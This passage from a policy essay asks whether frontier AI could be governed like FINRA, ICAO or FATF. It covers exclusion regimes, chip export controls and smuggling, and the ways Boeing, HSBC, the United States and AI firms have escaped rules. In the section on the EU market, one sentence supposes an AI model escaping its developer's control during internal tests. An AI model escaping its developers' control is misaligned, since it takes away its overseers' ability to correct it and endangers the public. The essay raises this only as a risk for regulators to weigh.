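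The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the public will distrust a body that measures only the risks companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society included in oversight. Thomas would reserve the industry body for catastrophic risks. That seems sensible to the extent that other agencies handle other risks, but it gives the industry body a narrower job than the phrase "a FINRA for AI" suggests.

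### How much power can a private body have?

American courts let private organisations help to regulate an industry only if a public authority keeps control. The Cato Institute points out that a private AI regulator with little supervision might be unconstitutional and would be hard to hold to account, but that government review of every important decision would bring the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Securities regulation has moved steadily towards closer government supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman compared his agency's power to a shotgun kept behind the door, but in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry's rules and penalties.

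The Cato Institute would therefore divide testing among several private bodies, each covering one kind of danger under the agency that knows most about it. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Only the government could impose penalties or block a release. This would make the legal position clearer, but a model can have several dangerous abilities at once, and developers would look for the most lenient body. The Cato Institute acknowledges the second problem and suggests a common minimum standard.

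Thomas sees a different advantage in a private board. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so he argues that a nonprofit would be better protected from politics because only its board could remove its governors. But in his design the supervisor approves the budget and can veto new governors, so an administration that wanted to punish one developer could still use either power to put pressure on the body.

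### Secret findings and foreign governments

FINRA can publish the name of a firm it punishes and explain what the firm did. If an AI body discovered that a model could break into a widely used operating system, publishing the details would help attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that excessive secrecy could turn the body into an extension of the intelligence agencies, but that too much caution about handling dangerous knowledge could leave some capabilities untested, and a foreign government might discover them first.

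Secrecy would also weaken the protections against industry control. Independent governors can't challenge a lenient decision without seeing the evidence, so at least some of them would need security clearances. Judges hearing an appeal and lawyers for a developer disputing a test would need them too. The body could publish whether a model passed and keep the method secret. That would tell customers what they most need to know, but they would have to trust the result.

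Thomas would not let foreign developers join, partly because of clearances. These developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them, and American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if it had passed the tests. He considers this normal, since foreign companies that list their shares in New York also follow rules they had no part in writing.

Allied governments may find it less normal to follow standards set by an American industry body. Nuclear operators dealt with this by founding a separate organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. Companies from both sides of the Cold War joined, and members inspect one another's plants much as INPO's do. Each country still kept its own regulator and the power to close a plant.

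Google's policy paper proposes a similar division for AI, according to Thomas. Each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. Britain has one of the best testing institutes, but the institute cannot block a release, so Britain does not yet issue an approval that the United States could recognise.

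## Shutting out those who do not comply

A country that recognises another's approvals can also stop recognising them. Aviation, finance and the treaty that protects the ozone layer all rely on this kind of exclusion, so a country that ignores the common standard can lose air routes, foreign capital or trade. In AI, the United States and the EU control advanced chips and access to a large market, both of which developers need. But American chip controls restrict buyers by nationality, regardless of their safety record.

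### Losing the right to land

An airline's right to fly abroad depends on its home aviation authority. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, countries must recognise the certificates that another country issues to aircraft and crews if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. If those requirements fall short, foreign governments may refuse the certificates, and even a careful airline can lose its routes.

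Since 1992, the FAA has run its own checks on how well countries supervise airlines, not on the airlines. According to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it judges each country against eight elements that ICAO considers critical. They include an adequate aviation law, qualified staff, regular surveillance and a way of resolving safety problems. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2, and publishes the results.

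When Bahrain entered Category 1 in 2024, its airlines became free to serve the United States and make code-share agreements with American airlines without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). Under a code-share agreement, one airline sells seats on another's flights. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation explained when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica.

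An FAA downgrade can be expensive even for a large country. The agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, while American airlines could still expand in Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023.

The EU's Air Safety List is harsher, because a listed airline cannot fly to, from or over the EU. Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities supervise them poorly. The committee that recommends changes to the list relies on ICAO's standards, so a country does not have to meet a separate European test.

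In June 2026 the EU removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list after 20 years. Kyrgyzstan's authority had suspended the certificates of five of the country's airlines, leaving seven, as part of its campaign to end the ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The ban therefore gave the government a reason to act against local companies it might otherwise have left alone. The long delay suggests the pressure was weak for a country with little air traffic to Europe.

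Passengers may add to the pressure. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline. The actual effect on bookings is probably smaller, since only 12 percent check the list before they fly.

### FATF's grey list

FATF's assessors examine a country's laws against money laundering and how well those laws work in practice. If the results are bad enough, the country generally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on its public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. FATF puts the countries it considers most dangerous, including North Korea and Iran, on a separate "black list".

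FATF asks banks to take a country's grey-listing into account when they assess risk. It does not tell them to stop dealing with the country or even to apply stricter checks to all customers there. Many banks go further and demand more documents, hold up payments, charge more, or close the accounts of banks in the listed country. Missing criminal money can lead to large penalties, such as TD Bank's $3.1 billion, and a small country's business is rarely worth that risk.

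*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries with weak institutions are both more likely to be listed and less attractive to investors, so simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would be misleading. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a machine-learning method called the lasso to select, from many possible factors, those that best predicted capital flows or listing, and held these constant. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

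This method can correct only for factors the researchers measured. If FATF lists a country during a corruption scandal, investors may be leaving because of the scandal. Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, found no general effect of listing on international bank flows.

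The United Arab Emirates is an exception to the IMF average. It was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment rose to about $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023. A rich financial centre can probably keep investors who would leave a poorer country. The 7.6 percent figure is a rough average from one study, and countries vary a good deal around it.

There is better evidence that listing changes laws. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime. Governments also know how to get off the list. South Africa, listed in February 2023, had to complete 22 actions. FATF sent a team to verify the reforms and removed the country in October 2025.

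### Trade with countries outside the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined. Article 4 therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

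A country that had not joined the treaty could still avoid these restrictions if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it.

Each new member made staying out more expensive, because non-members had fewer countries left to trade with. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, because once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. From 1991 the treaty also had a common fund that paid developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined only after members had agreed to create it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to the trade rule and how much to the fund.

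The restrictions did nothing about cheating by members. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling too slowly. The following year, another group traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions later dropped. Scientists could detect the cheating from air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away, but no comparable method exists for finding an AI model a company has trained in secret.

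### Four conditions for exclusion

Exclusion works in these three cases under similar conditions. The excluded party must need the market or network, and a few gatekeepers must control access to it, since every gatekeeper loses business by turning a customer away and may be tempted to let the customer in. In finance, a few large banks handle most international payments in dollars, so their decisions are hard to avoid.

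An agreed test makes it easier to persuade other countries to help. Kyrgyzstan could not easily dismiss ICAO's standards as a European plot, because it was a member of ICAO. Finally, excluded companies and countries need a way to be readmitted, because they have no reason to improve if they will stay excluded whatever they do.

The compliance calculation from the first section shows why this last condition matters. The hypothetical developer there ran its safety tests only because it risked losing a $1 billion market as well as paying a fine. If its nationality will shut it out of that market whether or not it complies, only the fine can influence its decision, and skipping the tests is again more profitable.

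| Regime | What the excluded party loses | Main gatekeepers | Test | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Air routes | FAA and European Commission | ICAO standards | Pass a new assessment |
| Finance | Capital and easy payments | International banks | FATF Recommendations | Complete an action plan |
| Ozone treaty | Trade in CFCs and some products | Member states | Treaty limits | Join or prove compliance |
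| Advanced chips | Computing power | United States and a few allies | Mainly location of the company or its parent | None based on AI safety |
| EU market for AI | About 450 million potential users | European Commission | AI Act | Correct the breach |

### Chip controls exclude by nationality

Advanced chips meet the first two conditions better than almost anything else in AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them. TSMC needs machines that print fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) discusses the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory that control over such chokepoints lets Washington deny its adversaries key technology.

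The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important tools, have added their own controls. The Dutch company ASML has never been able to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

The United States has alternately tightened and loosened its rules on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for China with case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that exports not delay orders from American customers and limits shipments to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's technical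 performance, and the buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

These conditions protect American supply and keep the best chips out of China. None requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework or report incidents.

The bureau tightened the rules again on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760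 of them would reach the threshold, while a frontier developer may use tens of thousands.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

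In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement covers companies with a parent headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A Chinese developer in Singapore therefore cannot avoid the controls by adopting better safety practices than its American competitors, while an American developer that ignores its own safety framework can still buy as many chips as it can afford.

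Signing a safety pledge did not protect the Chinese developer Zhipu from trade restrictions. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In January 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named there, on the grounds that it was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. The American government may have had good security reasons, but they were unrelated to whether Zhipu had kept its Seoul commitments, and keeping them would not get it removed from the list.

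Washington designed the controls to hold back a military and economic rival, so by that standard this is not a failure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. But a country can't easily use chips to reward safety if it intends to withhold them from its rival anyway.

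The Biden administration came somewhat closer to conditional access with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to give advanced chips and models to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. Most of these measures concerned theft and diversion, so the rule did not test whether a model was safe. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it. The June order against Anthropic also divided users by nationality, but it eventually shut everyone out.

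### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips into China or by renting chips that stay abroad. Renting was generally legal before November if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was Chinese. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was mapping these rentals in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap in the controls.

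The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, involves both methods. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented some to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

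Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, which would mean at least several hundred thousand chips.

Part of the evidence for smuggling is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. However, China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them, so a legal server that travels through Malaysia can also add to the gap. The figures include ordinary servers too. Prices are better evidence, because servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers are likely to cost that much. The total remains uncertain, but these figures are hard to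 explain without substantial smuggling.

Shutting out AI developers is harder than shutting out airlines, because a developer in Beijing can use a rented chip in Malaysia, while an airline on the EU's list can't keep landing in Frankfurt unnoticed. The November rule should make renting harder, and companies seem to be doing more than it requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. Banks react similarly to FATF's grey list. But the rule still has gaps, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

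Even leaky export controls can be useful if they make computing power scarcer or more expensive. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough policies toward China, argues that well-designed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive models, partly because developers have learned to do more with less computing power. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers down but do not keep them out of the field.

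### Could cloud companies be the gatekeepers?

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip is hard to take back once a customer has it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have around 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, so a few companies control most of the access. Under the November rule, suppliers and data centres already have to find out where a customer's parent company is based. They could also ask whether a developer has a safety framework and an independent audit, but none of the main AI laws requires this.

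The cloud companies that would enforce an exclusion have a stake in the outcome. Google trains its frontier models on its own machines, and Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank that drops a customer in a grey-listed country loses a little revenue, but a cloud company that dropped a frontier developer could lose one of its largest customers and part of its investment. A cloud company that trains its own models would also have to apply the rule to itself. A public authority would therefore have to make the decision, and the cloud company would only carry it out.

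### The EU market

The EU comes closest to excluding AI companies for what they do. Its AI Act covers any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. If the Commission restricts a model, the provider can correct the problem and return.

Italy has shown that shutting out a company can quickly bring it into compliance. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. After the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave people a way to object to its use in training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The order rested on privacy law and the changes were easy to make, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would accept a more demanding condition, such as delaying a new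 model for six months.

Companies can also choose to keep their products out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models directly. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

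These decisions cost the companies fairly little, because Meta gives Llama away and Apple kept selling iPhones. Neither withdrew its main business, and Meta earns nearly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, including countries outside the EU. The EU therefore has much more leverage over a product that already makes money there than over one that a company has yet to launch. That leverage should grow as European businesses come to depend on frontier models, but losing access to those models would then also do Europeans more harm.

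A more serious limit is that exclusion protects Europeans from only some dangers. An airline barred from European airspace cannot crash there. But an AI model never sold in Europe could still help someone attack a European hospital from another continent, or escape its developer's control during internal tests in California. The developer could also offer Europe an older model that meets the rules and keep a more dangerous one for other markets. Exclusion does not remove these dangers itself, so it has to work through the developer's desire for European revenue.

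### Why software is hard to exclude

Exclusion works only if the gatekeeper can still withhold something. A gatekeeper can't withhold an open-weight model after it is published, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary disks, so they are easy to copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

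The American government faced this problem in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written a popular email encryption program. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to more ordinary export rules, because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, concludes from this that restrictions can work where there are physical chokepoints, but not on trained models, which are just files.

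The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted models whose developers had published the weights. An exporter would have needed a licence to send a closed model to a foreign partner, but not to publish an equally capable one. The rule largely accepted that requiring a licence for weights everyone already had would achieve nothing.

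Open-weight models also limit how long a country can keep others away from a new capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap varies with the task and how it is measured, but it has remained a matter of months. If a government bars a company from the newest closed model, the company can therefore expect to download something similar fairly soon. The delay can still give defenders time to fix software flaws that the new model can find, but it is much less useful as a long-term penalty.

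Cody goes too far, though, in treating chips and models as separate cases, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run. A country with few chips can run fewer copies, serve fewer users and do less research on the next model. An article in Just Security rightly says that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### No list of countries

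For states, AI governance has no equivalent of FATF's grey list or the FAA's Category 2. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of AI systems. Each party must report on its measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose. Parties are supposed to settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means.

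The convention neither lists countries that break its rules nor restricts trade with them. A country that never joins keeps the same access to chips, cloud services and foreign markets. No other AI treaty provides for exclusion.

Most proposals for international AI governance have focused on cooperation. Microsoft identifies four functions for AI governance from bodies such as ICAO and FATF: managing global risks, setting standards and helping countries apply them consistently, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. Exclusion is not one of the four, although it is much of the reason countries follow both bodies' standards.

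To list non-compliant countries, assessors would first need something in each country to assess. ICAO can audit a country's aviation authority, and FATF's assessors can check whether prosecutors bring money-laundering cases. A finding that a country's regulator, rather than a particular firm, meets a common standard is called jurisdictional certification. It would be difficult in AI today, even with an international body to do it, because few countries have a regulator for frontier models to assess. Governments would also have to agree on what to withhold from a country that failed. The most valuable input is advanced chips, and the government that controls them has already decided on other grounds who may have them.

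## How powerful actors escape the rules

The rules of aviation, banking and trade have worked less well against Boeing, HSBC and the United States than against Kyrgyz airlines or small countries on FATF's grey list. Powerful companies and governments influenced the people who had to enforce the rules, or made enforcement too damaging to attempt. AI companies and the governments that support them can do the same.

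### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it relied on Boeing employees to approve much of the 737 MAX. These employees, called authorized representatives, judged for the FAA whether a design met its rules, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea and killed all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian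 Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of how this happened. The staff found that Boeing's representatives had known about several warning signs. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. Four representatives knew about the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

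In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail, and within hours it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't know about the change.

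Some of this was legal. Boeing had no duty to share the ten-second result, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. The committee's staff blamed the rules themselves, as well as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

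After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to cope while Boeing worked on the software.

After the second 737 MAX crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. China acted on March 11, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on March 12. That evening the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded it on March 13, followed later that day by the United States.

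The FAA said it had been waiting for data. This was a reasonable principle, and China, then in a trade war with the United States, may have had other motives for acting quickly. But the FAA had had its own forecast of further crashes for months. Some of the evidence that changed its mind came from Boeing, which called that morning to show how similar the two flights had been.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf and can fine a manufacturer that pressures them.

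The same law gave Boeing two years to certify the remaining versions of the 737 MAX before a stricter standard for cockpit warnings applied. When Boeing was about to miss the deadline in 2022, its chief executive said it might have to cancel the largest version. Congress lifted the deadline that December, in return for smaller safety improvements.

Boeing also avoided a criminal conviction over the crashes. In 2021 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to certain terms. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the terms, but they reached a new settlement with the company in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge.

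### Why HSBC kept its American licence

HSBC, a British bank, got a similar agreement in December 2012. It admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its US subsidiary, and that it had illegally processed about $660 million in payments involving countries under sanctions, including Iran and Sudan. Prosecutors charged none of its employees, and the bank paid the US government about $1.92 billion, which one analyst estimated was roughly five weeks of its income.

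The Justice Department had considered going further and making HSBC plead guilty. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision. The department's money-laundering section recommended a guilty plea in early September 2012. The plea would have forced the Comptroller of the Currency to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter.

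On September 10 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, copying the US Treasury secretary. He suggested that American authorities were treating British banks unfairly and warned that prosecuting a bank of this importance could spread financial trouble to others. The next day, British regulators told American officials that even the threat of losing the charter "could result in a global financial disaster".

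In November, Attorney General Eric Holder personally offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement. It was supposed to be a final offer with a one-week deadline, but the bank negotiated for another month and got better terms. Under the first draft, executives who failed a compliance review would lose their whole bonus for the year, but the final version made that penalty optional for senior executives.

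Republican staff investigating a Democratic administration compiled this evidence, and the full committee never adopted their report, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* noted that no other committee member dissented. The Justice Department withheld its records, so the emails mostly show what Treasury officials understood the department's reasons to be. However, Holder himself told senators in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. Two months later he said people had misconstrued this and that banks were "not too big to jail".

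HSBC's loss from exclusion, X in the compliance calculation, would have been enormous because the bank needed the charter to do business in the United States. But a threat that would also hurt millions of bystanders is hard to carry out, and HSBC ended up paying only the fine.

Later cases suggest that the officials were too fearful of convicting a very large bank. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2014, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. Neither case caused a financial panic, partly because American regulators spared both banks the penalty they feared most, the loss of their licences.

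### A trade court without judges

A WTO dispute begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, usually after 60 days, the complaining country can ask for a panel of trade experts, normally three, to judge the case. The other side can block the first request but not the second. Either side can appeal the panel's ruling on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case.

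A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators can then set the amount of retaliation, which should match the harm done.

Even when the World Trade Organization's dispute system worked, it favoured countries with large markets. In 2007, arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate by $21 million a year because the United States had kept illegal restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antigua's roughly 100,000 people, and the United States did not comply. Brazil won a dispute over American cotton subsidies and could threaten more than $800 million of retaliation. To avoid this, the United States paid Brazil $147 million a year and later another $300 million, but it kept many of its subsidies.

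The United States has since disabled the appeals stage. Appointments to the Appellate Body need the consent of every WTO member, and from 2017 the first Trump administration blocked all of them. By December 2019 the body had too few members left to hear a new case. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* reports that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy and signalled that WTO members should reconsider appeals as part of a wider reform.

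On November 24, 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States blocked the proposal, which was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials object that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In April 2026, they said their "fundamental concerns" had still not been addressed (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)).

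Some trade lawyers outside the United States share parts of this criticism. But the blockage goes far beyond correcting the Appellate Body's mistakes, because it lets any losing country escape a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The ruling then never takes effect, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in February 2026 over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, while blocking new appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

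Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, but the agreement binds only those that join, and the United States has not. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods. The WTO reports that the United States objected. Brazil can get a panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

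### Does FATF go easier on its largest members?

FATF has put large economies such as South Africa and, from 2021 to 2024, Turkey on its grey list, even though both are FATF members and belong to the G20.

FATF has never listed the United States, despite a serious weakness in its rules on company ownership. FATF's 2016 assessment found that the country did not comply with the standard on identifying a company's real owners, because most states let people set up a company without naming them. Listing depends on the overall results, and the United States did well on many other measures, such as investigating terrorist financing. FATF applied its normal test, but under that test the country with the world's most important financial system could remain a convenient place to hide money without being listed.

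Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and FATF raised the United States' rating in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement. A country trying to get off FATF's grey list could hardly do this, because FATF checks that reforms will last before it removes a country from the list.

Russia is a clearer example of political protection. FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but FATF's members decide by consensus and did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on the blacklist. In 2024, FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. In doing so, it implicitly conceded that its reviews had weighed too heavily on poor countries.

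Even equal treatment would have unequal effects. Banks can stop dealing with a small country as a precaution, but most could not stop dealing with the United States because they need dollars.

### How AI companies influence the rules

AI companies try to shape rules before they take effect. OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024, more than twice the annual budget of the government's testing centre for frontier AI.

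Lobbying alone doesn't prove that a company is trying to escape regulation, since it may be asking for better rules. But some companies have asked in private for less regulation than they supported in public. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called for regulation of powerful AI before Congress in May 2023. Documents that TIME obtained the following month show that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

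AI companies' biggest victory so far was probably the defeat of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models by size instead of by how people used them. The veto delayed California legislation on frontier models by a year, and the law that followed, SB 53, was mostly about transparency.

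Companies and investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a light national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Spending like this can discourage other legislators even if the target wins, because they know they could be next.

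A company can also refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse the code must still show the AI Office that they comply with the law, but each can propose its own method, which makes the office's work harder.

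The third tactic is to threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned law but would "cease operating" there if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days. Such a threat is weak if the company needs the market, but becomes stronger once schools, hospitals and other businesses depend on the product.

Developers could also avoid rules by moving their work to countries with laxer ones. Tshilidzi Marwala warns of this in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, comparing it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, but gives no example of a developer that has moved. Moving would do little to avoid the EU's law, which applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they train their models. It is more likely to work for dangerous experiments that never lead to a product.

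### Governments that protect their own companies

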